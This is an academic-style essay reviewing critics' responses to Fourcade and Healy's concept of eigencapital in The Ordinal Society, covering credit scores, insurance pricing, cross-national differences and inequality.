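This circulation could also help answer an old complaint about Bourdieu. If sociologists infer that a woman has cultural capital because she is successful, they can't then use her cultural capital to explain her success. Fourcade and Healy are open to the same complaint when they write that eigencapital is visible through its effects. But a credit score exists before a landlord or employer sees it, so researchers can check whether people with higher scores later get better treatment than others with the same income, education and connections. New York City's 2015 ban on using credit histories in hiring offers one such test. If good scores themselves gave applicants an advantage, that advantage should have shrunk once employers stopped looking at the scores.

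## How much does the concept explain, according to reviewers?

By November 2025, Healy had listed ten reviewers of *The Ordinal Society* in *Ordinal Exchanges*, a post on his website (Healy 2025). Seven of them had taken part in two journal symposia. Some of the ten say little about eigencapital because the book is about a whole society.

Sauder is the most favourable, counting eigencapital among the book's productive concepts because it clarifies how organisations sort people and with what effect. Viljoen, in *Every Relevant Detail*, finds it quite useful for describing what individuals gain from their place in digital rankings, but doubts that it explains how companies make money. Chorev is the least convinced. She greatly admired the book, but asks what sociologists learn from eigencapital.

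In *From the subprime to the premium, from California to fascism?*, Migozzi (2025) mentions the concept once, as a novel form of capital in Bourdieu's sense. Fourcade and Healy (2025) do not mention it in *Tales of light and darkness*, their reply to him and three other reviewers. That discussion is mostly about politics and how people might resist ordinal systems.

### One score or many?

Chorev takes eigencapital to be a single ranking that does not exist yet but is coming, and she asks who would want it. A credit card company and a university need to know different things about a person, so each would presumably prefer a measure designed for its own purpose. The book emphasises how fine-grained data have become, and she cannot see why organisations would gather such detail only to reduce it to one number. The only substantial evidence of such a ranking she knows of is China's social credit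 system, and she suspects that China is an exception because its government is so centralised.

Fourcade and Healy reply that they never predicted a world in which everyone has a place on one explicit scale. They add that China has several social credit systems, just as the United States has many competing credit scores. The same credit score can also lead to different decisions. In *Comment and Reply* (Brubaker, Fourcade and colleagues, 2025), an exchange between five sociologists about scoring, Rogers Brubaker points out that Fannie Mae, a company that buys mortgages from American lenders, has six minimum credit scores for certain loans. They range from 620 to 720, depending on such things as the borrower's other debts and the number of homes in the building. Someone with a score of 680 would qualify for some of these loans and not for others.

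The book gives some support to both sides. On page 117, Fourcade and Healy write that the data about a person are not "condensed down to a single quantity", which is what they told Chorev. But on page 121 they write of the "totality of one's interactions with the digital economy", and on page 129 of "one score that will bind them all". The last phrase is a joke about *The Lord of the Rings*, which Krippner quotes as an example of the book's playfulness, and a "totality" could be a long list of numbers. Still, Fourcade and Healy had written in 2017 that übercapital would become real only if several developments fused into one system of measurement, and Brubaker also took that article to be about forces pushing towards a generalised metric. Chorev is therefore wrong about the definition, but her reading of it as a forecast is understandable.

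If eigencapital is a list of scores instead of a single score, we often can't say which of two people has more of it. Suppose one woman repays every loan and has 40 followers, while another has missed several payments and has 400,000 followers. A bank would favour the first and an advertiser the second. Neither has more eigencapital in general unless we decide how many followers make up for a missed payment. Eigencapital can still help explain who does well with a particular bank or platform, but using it to explain who is at the top of an ordinal society is harder.

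Soon after *The Ordinal Society* came out, Genicot argued in *Classer, évaluer, hiérarchiser* that the scores also differ in kind. A credit score is a statistical prediction of what a borrower will do. A passenger's rating of a taxi driver expresses a preference and measures the driver's reputation without predicting anything. Matching systems, such as the French platform Parcoursup, which pairs students with universities, have other aims and methods. Genicot thinks the book tends to treat customer ratings and credit scores alike, but he presents this as a reason to extend its analysis, not to reject it. He does not use the word eigencapital, though he describes digital traces as a resource that people have to learn to manage.

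### Why do insurers still use groups?

Krippner finds the book's argument almost wholly convincing, but thinks it has a "somewhat totalizing feel". Her main example is insurance. Insurers still rely mostly on categories such as age, gender and marital status, even though companies advertise devices that track customers' driving, walking and sleep and promise them individual prices. Fourcade and Healy write of a "fusion" between naming people and ranking them. Krippner suspects that the two can also interfere with each other, so that scores never become established in some markets.

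Fourcade and Healy answer that insurers have had less reason to change because the law allows them to keep their old categories, although the industry is now catching up fast. Their more fundamental answer is that a set of categories with prices attached and a set of individual scores are "two sides of the same coin".

*Comment and Reply* develops the second answer using data on people in car accidents. Among urban women without seat belts, for example, 996 were injured and 7,287 were not. Dividing the first number by the second gives a risk factor of 0.137. The factors for all eight groups are as follows.

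| Group | Without a seat belt | With a seat belt |
|---|---|---|
| Urban women | 0.137 | 0.066 |
| Rural women | 0.300 | 0.123 |
| Urban men | 0.078 | 0.035 |
| Rural men | 0.177 | 0.077 |

An insurer could treat these as eight classes and charge each a different price. Or it could give every customer points for gender, location and seat-belt use, and add them up to get a personal score. Both methods use the same information. Wearing a seat belt cuts the risk factor by more than half in every row, so its points could be roughly the same for everyone. Fourcade and Healy add that different kinds of people can end up with the same number under both systems. In an old American insurance table, a married man of 19 with driver training had the same rating as an unmarried woman of 18 without it.

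Krippner and Daniel Hirschman, her co-author in the exchange, accept the arithmetic but reply that insurers do not behave this way. American insurers knew how to price individual risk factors by the start of the twentieth century. They made little use of the technique because it conflicted with regulations, professional norms and the old idea of an insurance class as a community that shares its members' misfortunes. Today, insurers that use machine learning usually first put a customer in a demographic class, then adjust the price a little for behaviour.

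Krippner and Hirschman make the stronger argument about eigencapital, partly because Fourcade and Healy write in the same exchange that much of the moral power of "our current engines of eigencapital" comes from the claim to capture what people do. But a careful young man who pays more for car insurance because other young men crash has done nothing to deserve the higher price. If his price reflects his eigencapital, because categories and scores are interchangeable, eigencapital is as old as insurance tables and need not seem earned. If only recorded behaviour counts, eigencapital explains rather little about a very large market.

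The law can move this boundary. The National Organization for Women once sued car insurers in Pennsylvania for discriminating against low-mileage drivers, who happened to be women. It lost, but the state's regulators later banned pricing by gender, and insurers relied more on mileage. Fourcade and Healy note that American states do most of the regulating of private insurance, whereas strong federal rules apply to credit. This is one reason the old categories have lasted longer in insurance.

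The value of eigencapital also depends on what people consider fair. Fourcade and Healy cite the sociologist Barbara Kiviat's finding that insurance regulators and the public were sceptical about using credit scores to price car insurance, even though the scores predict how risky a customer is. Both groups seemed more accepting of data from a device in the car. If enough people object to using one market's scores in another, a good credit record will be worth less outside banking, so eigencapital will look less like capital.

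### Does it work the same way elsewhere?

Most of the book's evidence comes from the United States. Pardo-Guerra, who reviewed the book in the same symposium as Chorev and Krippner, asks whether eigencapital has the same "exchange value" in other countries. Mexico and Brazil are useful comparisons because people there use the same technology heavily. About 61 per cent of Mexicans and 66 per cent of Brazilians use smartphones, and Facebook use per head is higher in both countries than in the United States. Credit scores matter there too. But neither country has a direct equivalent of Credit Karma, a service that helps people track and manage their credit, and Pardo-Guerra thinks people there have different attitudes and incentives around personal data. He suggests comparing similar groups, such as the middle classes of Buenos Aires and Atlanta.

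He expects differences within countries too. A porter at a Cambridge college may have much less to do with digital rankings than a service worker in Manchester who uses Instagram to choose a place for brunch. Eigencapital may also matter less to the very poor and the very rich. A billionaire hardly needs a good credit score to get a bank's attention.

Fourcade and Healy agree that all this needs research, and decline to guess the results. They expect companies in poorer countries to target people less closely with advertising than American companies do, but think ranking could spread there through politics and through digital systems for paying benefits. Chorev mentions India's biometric identity system, Aadhaar, which let people without documents receive welfare. These people benefited from having any record, good or bad.

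The sociologist Elena Beliavskaya, of HSE University in Moscow, argues that the book attributes people's digital visibility mainly to the market, whereas in Russia the state has directed much of the sorting. She concludes that a general theory of ordinal society has yet to be written, and that it should also cover relations between people outside the economy.

The definition of eigencapital is not limited to markets, and Fourcade and Healy mention border control. It is harder to say what counts as a good position. A man who repays his debts promptly and goes to opposition rallies might have an excellent record with his bank and a terrible one with the police. In a country where the police can see the bank's records and the bank has to obey the police, the police's record of him could matter more.

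### Does it explain how companies make money?

Viljoen contrasts Tesla's insurance rates, which depend on each driver's record, with its self-driving software, which learns from pooled data. The company can also use driving data to improve its cars, sell general findings about drivers to other firms, nudge drivers into safer habits, and keep records to use against them in liability disputes. She thinks a driver's eigencapital might matter for the nudges and the liability records, but not for the improvements or the general findings. Even when a company acts on one person's data, its choices and the law determine whether the result helps or harms that person.

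She also observes that eigencapital seems to fade from view in the book's fourth and fifth chapters, on the digital economy and finance, as Fourcade and Healy turn from what individuals have to how firms vary prices and wages. She does not think this contradicts anything in the book, but it limits what the concept can explain.

Eigencapital is supposed to describe what people have, and a concept can do that well without explaining corporate profits, so its limit with pooled data is reasonable. But it should apply to prices, because Fourcade and Healy count better prices among the benefits of eigencapital. Its effect on prices is not obvious. A shop that knows a customer is wealthy and loyal might offer her a discount to keep her, or charge her more because she will pay it.

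Migozzi notices that "subprime" customers pay extra through higher interest, while "premium" members pay extra through subscription fees, which they regard as a matter of choice, convenience and distinction. Fourcade and Healy take up his point in their reply and describe an economy of "premiums" in which money determines how far people can take part in digital systems, from dating apps to chatbots. When someone gets better service by paying a fee, ordinary economic capital is enough to explain the difference.

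Krippner would build the account of digital society around another idea in the book, the "great unbundling", in which companies use digital technology to take products apart and sell the pieces. For example, someone who buys a vacuum cleaner may also have to subscribe to a service and give up personal data to use all of its functions. Fourcade and Healy answer that companies break things up as a first step towards ranking them. That is true when an insurer uses a driver's record to set her rate. But when Tesla trains software on her driving, it profits from the data without ranking her, so unbundling explains this case better than eigencapital does.

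### New inequalities or old ones?

Chorev sees a tension throughout the book. If the ordinal society is really new, it should create new kinds of inequality, yet much of the book describes how digital systems reproduce or magnify old ones. On this point she prefers Fourcade and Healy's 2013 article, which showed that old inequalities survived even as credit scoring gave more people access to credit. In her view, the book concentrates on the survival of discrimination and neglects inclusion.

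Fourcade and Healy's reply to the symposium does not answer this directly, but *Comment and Reply* contains evidence for both possibilities. They report that race does not appear to affect credit outcomes once lenders account for credit scores, but the scores themselves tend to correlate strongly with race. Lenders can therefore treat everyone with the same score alike and still give Black and white borrowers different terms on average. Viljoen quotes the book's phrase that differences the law "kicks out the door come back in through the window". The inequality is old, but it is now harder to challenge in court.

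Other differences have more to do with the scoring itself. During the financial crisis of 2008, American banks reduced the limits on many credit cards. Credit scores depend partly on how much of the limit a person uses, so many people's scores fell although their behaviour had not changed. If a woman owed $2,000 and her bank cut her limit from $10,000 to $4,000, the share she was using rose overnight from 20 to 50 per cent. Her neighbour, with the same income and debt but a different bank, might have kept a better score, and neither race nor class would explain the difference.

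Scoring can also create new groups. Krippner and Hirschman note that "subprime borrowers" exist as a category only because of credit scores, whereas women and young people were already groups before insurers started to charge them different prices. They think subprime borrowers might organise politically, but are less likely to do so than longer-established groups because people get the same score for different reasons. Many people in this new category were already at a disadvantage. Migozzi cites research showing that racial segregation in American cities created a natural market for subprime loans.

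Chorev's two possibilities are therefore compatible, but it is unclear how much each contributes. If people with the same income, education and race usually have similar scores, eigencapital is mostly a new name for existing advantages. It would explain much more only if cases like the two neighbours were common.

Brubaker also raises the possibility that scoring makes old inequalities larger. A company that knows only someone's age and gender has to treat her like the average member of her group. With detailed data, it can treat her better or worse based on her own record. In his view, even a perfectly impartial system would not reduce inequality, because it would only change the basis for unequal treatment.

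### Has anyone used eigencapital in research?

The three reviewers in the symposium with Chorev base their arguments on studies of single scores or of single markets such as credit and insurance, as do Fourcade and Healy in their reply. None of them cites a study that measures anyone's eigencapital.

Migozzi began fieldwork in South Africa in 2015, intending to study segregation and class through house prices. But the people he met, from township estate agents to bankers, kept bringing up credit scores. A bad score could keep someone from getting a mortgage, in a country where owning a home had become a symbol of justice after decades of legal barriers under apartheid. Migozzi argues that credit scoring has become a new way to sort people by race and place, now that the state no longer does so by law.

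Migozzi interpreted this using Fourcade and Healy's older concept, the classification situation, which suits a study of one kind of score in one market. Eigencapital would add something if a researcher followed the same people from one market to another. Such a study could begin in South Africa, where Migozzi found that people now face credit scoring when they rent a home as well as when they buy one.
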